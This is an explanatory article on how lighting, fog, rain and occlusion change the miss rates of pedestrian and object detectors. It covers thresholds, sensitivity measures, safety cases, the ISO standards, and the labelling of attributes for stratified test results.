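# How lighting, occlusion and other environmental attributes affect perception models, and how low sensitivity can be demonstrated

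## What does it mean for a detector to be sensitive to lighting or occlusion?

An object detector is a program that finds chosen kinds of objects, such as pedestrians, cars or traffic signs, in camera images. Many cars use one for automatic emergency braking, and driverless vehicles use them whenever they are moving. Today's detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of example images, and how well they work depends on the conditions in which the camera takes its picture. A detector may find almost everyone on a clear afternoon but miss far more people at night, in fog or behind a parked van. Light level, fog, rain and occlusion (the degree to which something hides an object) are environmental attributes, which are properties of the scene that a tester can describe and record. A detector's sensitivity to an attribute is how much its output or error rate changes when only that attribute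 changes.

### Boxes, thresholds and misses

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes. Each box is a rectangle around a supposed object, with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence between 0 and 1, which is higher when a real object is more likely. The list usually contains several overlapping boxes for the same person, so the software keeps the most confident one and drops the others that overlap it heavily. It then drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold that the engineers chose beforehand. The remaining boxes are the detections, and the brake acts only on them.

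Testers score a detector by comparing its detections with boxes that people drew by hand around the real objects. The boxes rarely match to the pixel, so testers usually divide the area they share by the total area they cover (the "intersection over union"). Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, follow common practice and accept a match when this figure exceeds 0.5. A detection of exactly the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5, so it fails. A real pedestrian without a matching detection is a miss. A detection without a matching pedestrian is a false positive, and so is a second detection of the same pedestrian.

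The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of real objects, and recall is one minus the miss rate. False positives per image are the total false positives divided by the number of images. Both figures change with the threshold, often by a lot. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0, which keeps every box, ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians. It missed 34% at 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, missed 1% at a threshold of 0 and 11% at 0.75.

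Lowering a detector's confidence threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a general-purpose detector's threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss no more than 20% of the objects in an average image. At night, the same threshold left 28 to 36% of the objects undetected. Lowering it until night-time misses fell below 20% again produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a braking system to act on. No threshold could recover every object, since 11 to 18% of them had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001.

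Researchers who compare detectors want a number that does not hang on one threshold. For pedestrians the custom, which goes back to Piotr Dollár and colleagues, is the log-average miss rate. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and reads off the miss rate at nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. The log-average is the geometric mean of the nine readings:

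log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats the middle reading, at 0.1 false positives per image, as a reasonable working condition for a real system.

The gap between a detector's log-average miss rates by day and by night can differ from the gap that people on the road would experience. The two averages are compared at equal false-alarm rates, which usually require different thresholds, whereas a car with a fixed threshold uses the same one day and night. Feifel and colleagues raise a separate objection, that the average gives little weight to the low thresholds at which a detector finds everyone close to the car. They trained 44 detectors and tested each on clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the braking distance they calculate for a car at 30 km/h. The highest threshold that kept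 misses in this group to a minimum varied widely, even between training runs of the same design, and seven of the 44 detectors missed somebody at a threshold of 0.01.

### Which attributes, and on what scale

Attributes can describe the scene, the object being detected or the sensor. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) lists the attributes that must vary across the images for a self-driving car at British crossings. Weather and daylight describe the scene. Distance (which sets a person's size in the image), pose and occlusion describe the pedestrian. Wear describes the sensor, since a camera lens gets scratched with age and the detector has to keep working despite the scratches.

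These categories overlap in practice. Rain streaks the air, wets the road and leaves drops on the lens, and in the driving simulator CARLA a single precipitation setting controls all three. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used CARLA for a study at NIST, the US standards institute, titled *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They replaced words like "night" and "foggy" with numbers, such as the sun's height in degrees and the fog's density in per cent, so that they could change one at a time.

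Occlusion also needs a scale. CityPersons, a standard set of street images for testing pedestrian detectors, grades it by the visible share of a person's box. "Bare" means at least 90% visible, "partial" means 65 to 90%, and "heavy" means less than 65%. For the 2019 detector CSP, Feifel and colleagues list log-average miss rates of 7.3%, 10.4% and 49.3% in these groups. The benchmark's main figure for CSP is 11.0%, because it covers only a "reasonable" subset that excludes heavily occluded people. The visible share is a crude measure, since it also matters which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined 17 joints individually and found that hidden hips, knees and ankles harmed detection more than a hidden upper body or head.

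Natural changes, such as dusk, drizzle or a parked van blocking the view, arise without regard to the detector. Adversarial changes, such as the printed patch that Vassilev and colleagues put on a simulated stop sign, are meant to make the detector fail, and their effect can be far worse than that of any change found in ordinary traffic.

### Difference, ratio and slope

Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 10% by night. The difference is 6 percentage points, or 60 more misses per thousand pedestrians, and the ratio is 2.5. The slope is the difference divided by the size of the change in the attribute. If the light measured 10,000 lux by day and 10 lux at night, a drop of three tenfold steps, the slope is 2 percentage points for every tenfold loss of light.

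These measures can rank the same detectors quite differently, as some invented figures make plain:

| Misses by day | Misses by night | Difference | Ratio | Share of daytime recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.4% | 1% | 0.6 points | 2.5 | 99% |
| 40% | 46% | 6 points | 1.15 | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 points | 1 | 100% |

Suppose darkness multiplies the miss rates of two detectors by 2.5. A detector that misses 4% of objects by day then misses 10% at night, and one that misses 0.4% by day misses 1% at night. The ratio is the same for both, but darkness adds ten times as many misses for the first. The change looks smaller when measured as recall, which for the first detector falls from 96% to 90%, a loss of about 6%.

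Something similar happens in real tests. Gauerhof and colleagues tested their detector on pedestrians of different sizes, both in full view and with more than three quarters of the body hidden. Occlusion raised the log-average miss rate from 46.8% to 62.2% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall, and from 8.0% to 25.7% for people 100 to 200 pixels tall. The increases are similar, at 15 and 18 percentage points, but the ratios are 1.3 and 3.2. The ratio is low for the smaller figures because the detector already missed about half of them in full view, so a reader with only the ratios might wrongly conclude that occlusion hardly matters for them.

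For safety, the difference is usually the most useful of these because it measures how many more people are missed. How large a difference is tolerable depends on the rest of the vehicle and is a matter for the safety analysis. The slope is useful when the harm is uneven along the scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests a drone detector in artificial fog of increasing density. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds. It fell by 0.545 in total, including 0.194 at the first and thinnest level of fog, and more than 90% of the loss had occurred by the sixth level. Testing only clear air and dense fog, then drawing a straight line between them, would badly underestimate the effect of haze. These numbers will not carry over to pedestrians in a street, but performance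 may also drop steeply at first there, which is a good reason to test mild conditions too.

Measured sensitivity depends on the threshold, whichever measure is used, so a sensitivity figure should be reported with its threshold, just as a miss rate should. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, a hidden right shoulder raised ALFNet's miss rate by 5.6 points at a threshold of 0 and by 15.5 points at 0.5. It raised Cascade R-CNN's miss rate by 0.9 and 7.6 points at the same thresholds.

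The condition that everything else stays the same is also hard to meet. Gauerhof and colleagues found that their detector did better on the smallest unoccluded pedestrians in snow, with a log-average miss rate of 39.3%, than on such pedestrians overall. People may stand out against snow, or the snowy videos may have been easier for some other reason. In the second case, the effect of snow is mixed with the effect of something else, which statisticians call confounding.

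### When the output changes and the errors do not

A detector's confidence can change a lot without causing an error. For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might find a pedestrian with confidence 0.9 in daylight and 0.6 at dusk. It detects the pedestrian both times, so the error rate is the same, but the margin above the threshold has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, and light drizzle could remove the rest. A much smaller drop, from 0.52 to 0.48, would make the detector miss the pedestrian.

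In the fog test on drones, fog lowered the contrast between the drone and its background, confidence fell, and boxes dropped out as they passed below the threshold. The remaining boxes were still well placed, with an average overlap of about 0.75 at every level of fog. Lighting can also make a detector's output fluctuate without steadily lowering it. The experiments in *PaniCar* (2025) used a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, filmed from five metres away. Four detectors kept a high confidence in the car when the lights were off or there was plenty of daylight, but their confidence varied over a much wider range in the dark with the lights on.

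Vassilev and colleagues based their assessment on the detectors' output. A simulated car drives towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors look for the sign. The test is whether their average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres away, the distance it needs for a comfortable stop on a dry road, and then stays at or above that level. The researchers also record how much the five detectors disagree. "Sensitivity" in the paper's title refers mainly to this disagreement, not to how one detector responds to one attribute. The first round covered 972 combinations of weather and occlusion. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most.

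A detector's confidence gives early warning of sensitivity, because a tester can compare it before and after a change in lighting or occlusion without waiting for misses to accumulate. But the same confidence score means different things in different detectors. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, compared stated confidence with the share of boxes that were correct. The average discrepancy stayed below 0.03 in all weather conditions for three YOLO detectors, but for Faster R-CNN, an older design, it was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 in a detector like Faster R-CNN is a reason to look closer, but the scores are not reliable probabilities that a box is correct.

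### Low sensitivity is not good performance

A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in every condition has no sensitivity, but it is unsafe in all of them. A broken detector that never reports anything also has no sensitivity, because its miss rate is 100% day and night. Making daytime performance worse can even lower a detector's sensitivity.

Mahin and colleagues tested a milder and more realistic case. They trained five detectors only on clear daytime images, tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and divided each detector's average score in those conditions by its score in clear ones. Faster R-CNN had the highest ratio, keeping 80% of its clear-weather average precision, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m scored higher in all four conditions because it started from 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Faster R-CNN. At night, YOLO11m scored 0.32 and Faster R-CNN 0.28, about half their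 scores in clear daylight.

Even this comparison does not show the operating point. At the thresholds for which the study gives separate figures, Faster R-CNN missed 61% of people at night and YOLO11m missed 64%, but more than two thirds of Faster R-CNN's "person" boxes held no person, against about a quarter of YOLO11m's. A claim of low sensitivity is therefore worth little unless it comes with the miss rate in the worst condition and the false alarms at the same threshold.

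### Operational design domain and safety case

Whether a given sensitivity matters depends on where and when the vehicle drives. Engineers design an automated system to operate in a particular set of conditions, including places, times of day, weather and types of road. J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls this set the operational design domain. In Gauerhof and colleagues' example, the domain is British roads in daylight, with variable weather. The detector's weakness at night is then harmless, provided that the car does not drive itself after dark. Fog is within the domain, so the detector's performance in fog needs evidence, but the public dataset they examined contained no fog.

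A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Gauerhof and colleagues start theirs from the requirement that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive from this that, throughout the operational design domain, the detector must identify pedestrians from 50 metres away and miss an object in no more than one frame in five. Measurements of its sensitivity to lighting or occlusion are evidence for or against the claim that it meets these requirements throughout that domain. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, as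 The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. It does not cover driver assistance, such as automatic braking in an ordinary car.

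## How small must the sensitivity be for the system to be safe?

The acceptable sensitivity depends on what the car does when the detector misses someone. Gauerhof and colleagues work it out for their self-driving car at a British crossing, in a derivation short enough to check.

### From a crossing to a limit

The car drives at up to 60 km/h. Comfortable braking on a damp road slows it by about 20 km/h every second, and the paper concludes that it needs around 50 metres to stop, which is the reason for the 50-metre requirement. The detector must also miss at most one frame in five and place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. All these requirements apply throughout the operational design domain.

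A car that loses 20 km/h per second stops from 60 km/h in three seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it covers 25 metres, not 50. (At a constant 60 km/h it would cover 50 metres in that time, which may be where the figure came from.) The requirement still makes sense, because the car needs the other 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for more than braking. The software needs several frames to confirm a detection and then time to decide how to respond, the brakes have to build up pressure, and the car should stop short of the crossing. The spare distance also has to allow for gentler braking, since losing 20 km/h per second means braking at more than half the acceleration of gravity, which most passengers would find uncomfortable. At half that rate, braking alone takes 50 metres, and the detector would have to find people from further away.

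The limit of one missed frame in five is less well justified. The reasons given are that the camera takes 30 images per second, the on-board computer may not identify every object in each image, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. No calculation derives the limit from these reasons, and its wording allows several readings. If it means that no five consecutive frames may contain more than one miss, two misses in a row violate it. If it means an average over the 45 frames in those 1.5 seconds, the detector may miss nine frames in a row, while the car travels five metres. A 20% miss rate over all pedestrians and frames does not show that the detector meets the limit under either reading, because a detector that misses the same fifth of pedestrians in every frame could have the same rate.

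The strict reading magnifies sensitivity. Suppose misses occur at random, in 1% of frames by day and 6% at night. About 1 in 1,000 runs of five frames then contains two or more misses by day, and about 32 in 1,000 do at night. A sixfold rise in the miss rate therefore breaks the requirement more than thirty times as often.

The 50 cm limit is a judgement about how much room a pedestrian needs. The usual matching rule does not check whether the system meets this limit, because a box can match perfectly in the image while the car's distance estimate is off by metres.

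Sensitivity matters for the requirement to perform in every situation, which sets a maximum miss rate for each condition but does not limit how much the rate may differ between conditions. A detector that gets much worse in rain still passes if its miss rate there is below the maximum. If the detector cannot stay below the maximum in some condition, the engineers can exclude that condition from the operational design domain, and the car then has to hand over to a driver or fall back to a safe mode when the condition arises.

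### Safety contracts

The maximum acceptable sensitivity depends on the rest of the vehicle, so safety engineers often write it as a contract. The contract lists guarantees, such as finding every pedestrian above a certain size who is less than half hidden, and the assumptions under which the detector must meet them. It might assume that the quality of the camera image is known, and that a later component checks the detections over time and compares them with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Each assumption must be another component's guarantee. If the radar team never guaranteed that radar would find pedestrians in heavy rain, the detector's contract cannot assume that it will.

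No detector finds every pedestrian, so the guarantees need an acceptable failure rate. A criterion could require the detector to find 95% of pedestrians with a confidence above 0.7, and the remaining errors to be spread equally across all scenarios. The second requirement demands low sensitivity, but "equally" has to refer to miss rates rather than numbers of misses. For example, if 800 pedestrians are present by day and 200 at night, and the detector misses 25 in each group, its miss rate is 3.1% by day and 12.5% at night. Exactly equal rates would mean zero sensitivity, which no finite test can demonstrate, so the criterion also needs a margin.

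Equal error rates also don't mean equal risk. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, simulated a self-driving car among other cars, with the same probability of missing a hazard everywhere. Above 15 metres per second, errors on the open road added more to the risk of a serious accident than errors at intersections. At lower speeds, where the model allows only minor accidents, errors at intersections added more risk. A uniform limit would therefore be too strict in some places or too loose in others.

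### Why an average can pass when the night fails

Suppose that 80% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day, when the detector misses 1%, and 20% at night, when it misses 6%. The average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If the limit is 3%, the detector passes on average, but its night miss rate is twice the limit, and 60% of its misses happen at night. The average also depends on how much of the driving is at night. For a taxi with 60% of its encounters at night, the same detector misses 4%.

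Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used real recordings to test whether a limit on false lidar detections of cars held in both clear weather and rain. The same reasoning applies to missed cars. They chose a threshold on clear-weather scenes so that on average no more than 10% of the accepted detections in a frame would be false. The average was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones did not get worse in the rain, so monitoring that measure alone would not have revealed the increase. The rainy scenes also came from other places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause. The result also counts every frame as separate evidence, and when they counted whole recordings instead, there were too few to decide either way.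 They conclude that meeting a target in one condition is not evidence of meeting it in another until it has been tested there.

Meeting the limit separately in clear weather and in rain protects against a change in how often it rains, as long as the clear weather and rain on the road resemble what the tester recorded. The study also shows that a detector can meet any limit on false detections by rejecting nearly everything, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as free of errors. Thresholds that still met a 1% limit when carried over to a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Similarly, a detector can meet a limit on misses by accepting nearly everything, so that limit needs to be paired with one on false detections.

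### Misses that persist

Because a braking system does not act on single frames, the risk from missed detections depends partly on whether the misses are independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

But the misses are not independent, because whatever causes one usually persists into the next frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and gives each tracked object a hidden property, "detectable" or not. A pedestrian in a dark coat under a broken street lamp will be just as hard to see a tenth of a second later. Suppose that the detector never finds 2% of pedestrians and misses the other 98% at random in about 8% of frames. The miss rate per frame is still about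 10%, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 2%, which is 2,000 times higher than if the misses were independent.

Real misses can last much longer than five frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object that a 3D detector missed for about 16 seconds. How long a miss can safely last depends on the tracker, the component that keeps a record of objects between frames. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

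Engineers can work backwards from the tracker's rule to a miss rate per frame. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does it for an aircraft that has to recognise a certain sign while taxiing. The system as a whole may fail to detect the sign at an average rate of no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. If the software gets n images of the sign and gives up once it has missed at least y of them, and p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, the probability of failure is

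P(failure) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from y to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. The tracker's rule makes an enormous difference. If the software needs the sign in four images out of five, p has to be below about 0.45% to meet the target. If it needs ten out of thirty, p can be as high as 36%. A detector that misses 1% by day and 6% at night fails under the first rule in both conditions and passes comfortably under the second.

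This reassuring result depends on the formula's assumption that misses are independent, though. If, for one sign in a thousand, the detector misses the sign in every image of it, the system fails at least ten times in 10,000 operations, five times the target, however many images it gets.

A requirement can assume that frames fail independently without stating it. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a network that finds lane markings from the requirement that a car stay within its safe area on a motorway with less than one failure in 100 million hours. One step limits any run of frames without detected markings to fewer than 94, and the paper concludes that up to 79.8% of frames may have no detected markings. That figure assumes independence, because 0.798 multiplied by itself 94 times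 is about 6 in 10 billion, the probability the paper allows elsewhere. A stretch of worn paint or low sun would produce 94 empty frames in a row far more often than this calculation implies. The paper warns that systematic failures, set off by particular inputs or gaps in the training data, can persist with certainty. Its final requirement for recall, above 0.910, is much stricter than 79.8% empty frames would suggest, but it is still an average over frames.

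Popov and colleagues' simulation has a related weakness. They assume that the car always finds a hazard eventually, after 0.8 seconds on average at high speed on the open road, so the simulation doesn't cover a hazard that stays invisible for 16 seconds. Under this assumption, a car that at first overlooks one hazard in a thousand has only about a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, and about a 0.12% chance of a minor one. At the rate they cite for human drivers in Germany, one accident in 100,000 hours, the chance of an accident over the same time would be about 9%.

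The sensitivity limit should therefore apply to the share of encounters in which the detector does not find the person in time, rather than to the miss rate per frame. The same number of extra misses may do little harm if fog spreads them over every approach, but may be fatal if darkness concentrates them on the same few people.

### What the standards require

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address this topic for road vehicles. One is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with failures in which nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a working camera cannot make out a pedestrian at dusk. It calls a condition that sets off such a failure a triggering condition. Darkness, fog and occlusion can all be triggering conditions.

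The manufacturer identifies the hazards, sets an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains, and looks for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. It then chooses tests and validation targets, which are values that support the claim that the system meets the criterion. It tests known scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and monitors the cars once they are on the road. ISO 21448 lists several accepted rationales for the criterion. For instance, the criterion can require the new system to be at least as good as a comparable existing one, to prevent more harm than it causes, or to carry a risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

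None of this yields a miss rate. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, went through the standard clause by clause and found that the binding clauses they examined allow a manufacturer to evaluate every risk without numbers. An annex contains a worked example for automatic emergency braking, but it concerns a car that brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The example's benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. There is no such example for missed pedestrians. According to Patel and Jung, the annex's statistical argument also assumes a single environment, so it doesn't address differences between day and night.

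ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to machine learning. Its introduction states that it is "not possible" to give detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its risk is low enough. The nearest thing to a rule on sensitivity, which Patel and Jung point out, is that developers must identify when the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input range and report this to the team responsible for the larger system.

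The two documents leave a gap between them. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the analysis of hazards and risk from its scope. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes it for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's risk criterion down into error rates for the AI component. The paper says nobody has done this for systems that drive themselves but can call on a human to take over. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

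### Fixing a margin before the test

The annex to ISO 21448 does supply a formula that can be turned to missed pedestrians. It splits a tolerated rate of harm into a chain:

tolerated rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(dangerous situation) × P(nobody averts the collision) × P(serious injury),

where each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Take some invented numbers. The safety analysis accepts one serious injury from this cause in 10 million hours. When the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is actually in its path 20% of the time, nobody averts the collision in half of those cases, and 20% of the collisions cause a serious injury. The three probabilities multiply to 0.02, so the car may fail to brake once in 200,000 hours. If it has an encounter in which it needs to brake every 20 hours, it may fail in one encounter in 10,000.

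A camera detector alone is unlikely to achieve a rate as low as one miss in 10,000 encounters. Popov and colleagues, judging by image-recognition benchmarks, call even one missed hazard in 1,000 "very optimistic". If radar finds 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera detector misses, the detector's limit rises to one miss in 100 encounters. The detector's contract must then state the radar performance it assumes in each condition, because a parked van can hide a child from both sensors at once.

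The sensitivity margin is the limit on the miss rate minus the miss rate in the reference condition. If the limit is 1% of encounters and the detector misses 0.4% in clear daylight, the margin is 0.6 percentage points. The limit may be different at night. If pedestrians and other drivers avert half of the potential collisions by day but none in the dark, the night limit falls to 0.5% and the margin to 0.1 points. Because the margin is calculated by subtraction, a detector that misses less by day has a larger margin at night. This is harmless as long as the limit itself still applies alongside the margin. Otherwise, a later software version with worse daytime results could use the full old margin and exceed the limit.

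Testers should set the acceptable loss before they see any results, because anyone who has seen that a detector loses 0.8 points at night can find reasons why 0.8 is acceptable. Patel and Jung fixed their limits, their error probability and the conditions to compare before they computed any outcome. They recorded these with a date in version control, along with their predictions and the results that would count against them. A margin for a pedestrian detector should come with the confidence threshold, the limit on false alarms, the range of each attribute and the unit of counting, which should be encounters. The number of encounters needed has to be calculated separately.

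Shahbeigi and colleagues' lane requirements show how hard this is to stick to. They used a model of how errors build up over consecutive frames to derive a minimum accuracy of 0.973. After considering the car's other safeguards and the validation results, they lowered it to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. The other safeguards may well justify the change, but the paper does not show how much each contributes, and a requirement changed after validation partly reflects how well the detector performed.

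Putze and colleagues object to the formula because several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same injury, so it needs to sum over all of them. The probabilities also depend on the car. A system that prefers main roads meets fewer pedestrians than one that uses side streets, and figures from human driving may not apply. They propose a sum in which each triggering condition has its own terms, starting with how often it occurs and how likely the hazardous behaviour is when it does. The miss rate at night then enters the calculation separately. Every term needs its own evidence, however, and they leave open how to obtain it. They still want a quantitative approach, since driving enough kilometres to measure the injury rate directly is not feasible. Where Popov and colleagues cannot measure a probability, they vary it and look for the value at which the risk of an accident becomes unacceptable.

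Shahbeigi and colleagues hold that some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur. Intermittent misses can be assessed with probabilities, but a failure that testers can reproduce must be removed during development, and finding one means repeating the safety process. On this view, a detector that consistently misses people in dark coats at dusk is unacceptable, even if such people are rare enough that its overall miss rate stays within the margin.

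## What does a breakdown of test results by attribute show?

To find out whether a detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, a tester can start with existing recordings. The tester labels every pedestrian in the test images with attributes such as light level, occlusion and clothing, sorts pedestrians who share a label into groups called strata, and calculates the miss rate in each. A stratum can also combine attributes, such as dark clothing and heavy occlusion. The method is cheap because it needs no new driving, but it covers only conditions that somebody recorded. The strata also usually differ in more than the attribute used to define them, so a raw comparison can mislead.

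A breakdown by attribute works better for misses than for false alarms, because a false alarm involves no real pedestrian whose occlusion level could be recorded. *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses only recall for attributes of a person. For attributes of a whole image, such as fog, it can also count false alarms.

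### Where the labels come from

Occlusion labels often come from segmentation masks, which record what each pixel shows. Feifel and colleagues divide the number of pixels that belong to a pedestrian by the area of the box around the whole body. If the result is below 60%, the person may be occluded, and the other pixels in the box indicate whether by objects, such as cars and plants, or by other people. The masks contain no depth, so they can't distinguish a car behind someone from a car in front. The researchers expect distance data to improve the classification.

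Their labels changed the ranking of the detectors. Of the four designs they trained, one had the worst average log-average miss rate on the standard "reasonable" subset, at 11.6%, but the second-best on the 348 clearly visible people close to the car, at 4.5%. The standard subset contains mostly small, distant pedestrians and leaves out some people standing right in front of the car.

CityPersons has no exact occlusion figures, so Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a thesis from the same project as the study by Bayzidi and colleagues, estimated them. Smajić fitted a formula to 3.3 million simulated pedestrians whose true occlusion was known. For a person about 100 pixels tall, it comes to roughly

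occlusion ≈ 0.11 + 0.72 × (share of the box's rows that show none of the person) + 0.20 × (share of its columns that show none of the person).

The estimate was off by 9.6 percentage points on average for simulated pedestrians, and Smajić could not check it on real ones. The formula also gives very different estimates for different kinds of occlusion. If a parked car hides someone's lower half, half the rows are empty and the estimate is 47%. If a wall hides the left half, half the columns are empty and the estimate is only 21%. The estimate for a fully visible person is 11%.

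*Occlusion for Free* (2026) needs no masks. It compares two estimates of a person's distance from a single camera and treats disagreement between them as a sign of occlusion. Given one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian, the method scores the occluded one higher 91% of the time. But this figure covers only people the detector found, and the detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians, against 3% of visible ones. With hand-drawn boxes for everyone, the figure is 89%.

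Bayzidi and colleagues calculate brightness and contrast directly from the pixels, as the average and the spread of the grey values. They also measure how sharply the grey level changes at a person's outline. This change is slight for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building. Pixel brightness is a poor measure of light level, though, because a camera compensates for dusk with a longer exposure or more amplification. The average grey value may hardly change while the image becomes more blurred or noisy.

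Weather labels usually come from records, such as the fog density and road wetness that a simulator stores with each image. For real images, somebody usually has to choose a word, and one word can cover very different conditions. In the images Gauerhof and colleagues labelled as snow, for example, snow lay on the ground but none was falling.

Some attributes, such as clothing colour, are in neither the masks nor the records. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents the Systematic Weakness Detector, which labels such attributes with CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a short text fits an image. The researchers cut out each pedestrian, discarded the smallest cut-outs, used CLIP to choose between labels such as "bright" and "dark" clothing, and checked 60 cut-outs per label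 by hand. On street images from the Cityscapes dataset, 65% of CLIP's "dark" labels and 85% of its "bright" labels were correct, but CLIP labelled only 23% of the brightly dressed people "bright".

### How wrong labels hide a difference

Wrong labels mix the groups, so their miss rates move closer together. Suppose a detector misses 12% of people in dark clothing and 4% of people in bright clothing. With CLIP's accuracy on Cityscapes, the "dark" group contains 35% brightly dressed people, and its miss rate is 0.65 × 12% + 0.35 × 4% = 9.2%. The "bright" group's miss rate is 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 12% = 5.2%. The true difference of 8 points has shrunk to 4. In general,

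observed difference = true difference × (p₁ + p₂ − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct labels in the two groups. This follows from the formulas of Gannamaneni and colleagues if the detector misses correctly and wrongly labelled people equally often.

This error can falsely support a claim of low sensitivity, because bad labels make a sensitive detector look insensitive. A tester who knows p₁ and p₂ can divide the observed difference by the factor in brackets, but the result is unreliable when the factor is small. For "blurry" and "not blurry" pedestrians in BDD100K, a large set of American driving images, the label accuracies were 71% and 48%, which gives a factor of 0.19. Only 60 cut-outs were checked per label, so one standard error either way gives a factor from about 0.1 to 0.28, and the true difference could be about 3.5 to 10 times the observed one.

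The researchers tested their correction on photographs of celebrities whose attributes people had already labelled. A network that should have recognised a person in every photo often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate based on CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

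The correction also assumes that labelling errors are independent of the detector's errors, which the researchers found is not always true. Poor light and heavy occlusion make a pedestrian hard both to label and to detect, so misses may be more common among wrongly labelled people. A full correction would need separate detector error rates for rightly and wrongly labelled people, but the tool leaves this out because it takes too much checking by hand. Automatic labels are therefore good for finding weaknesses, but supporting a claim that a difference is small requires labels that people have checked.

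### Searching for weak strata

Once every pedestrian has attribute labels, software can search all the strata for unusually high miss rates. The Systematic Weakness Detector uses the SliceLine algorithm to rank strata by both error rate and size, so that a stratum with only a few pedestrians does not rank first by chance. Nine attributes with two values each give 162 strata of one or two attributes, and allowing three attributes adds another 672.

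Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the search to Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. The detector missed about 6% of the pedestrians overall. In the worst of the five top-ranked strata, which held 14% of the pedestrians, the corrected miss rate was 22%. If that figure is right, this stratum accounts for more than half of all misses. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak strata. BDD100K contains many night scenes, so clothing colour may matter mainly after dark, but a stratum defined by clothing and occlusion cannot show whether it does.

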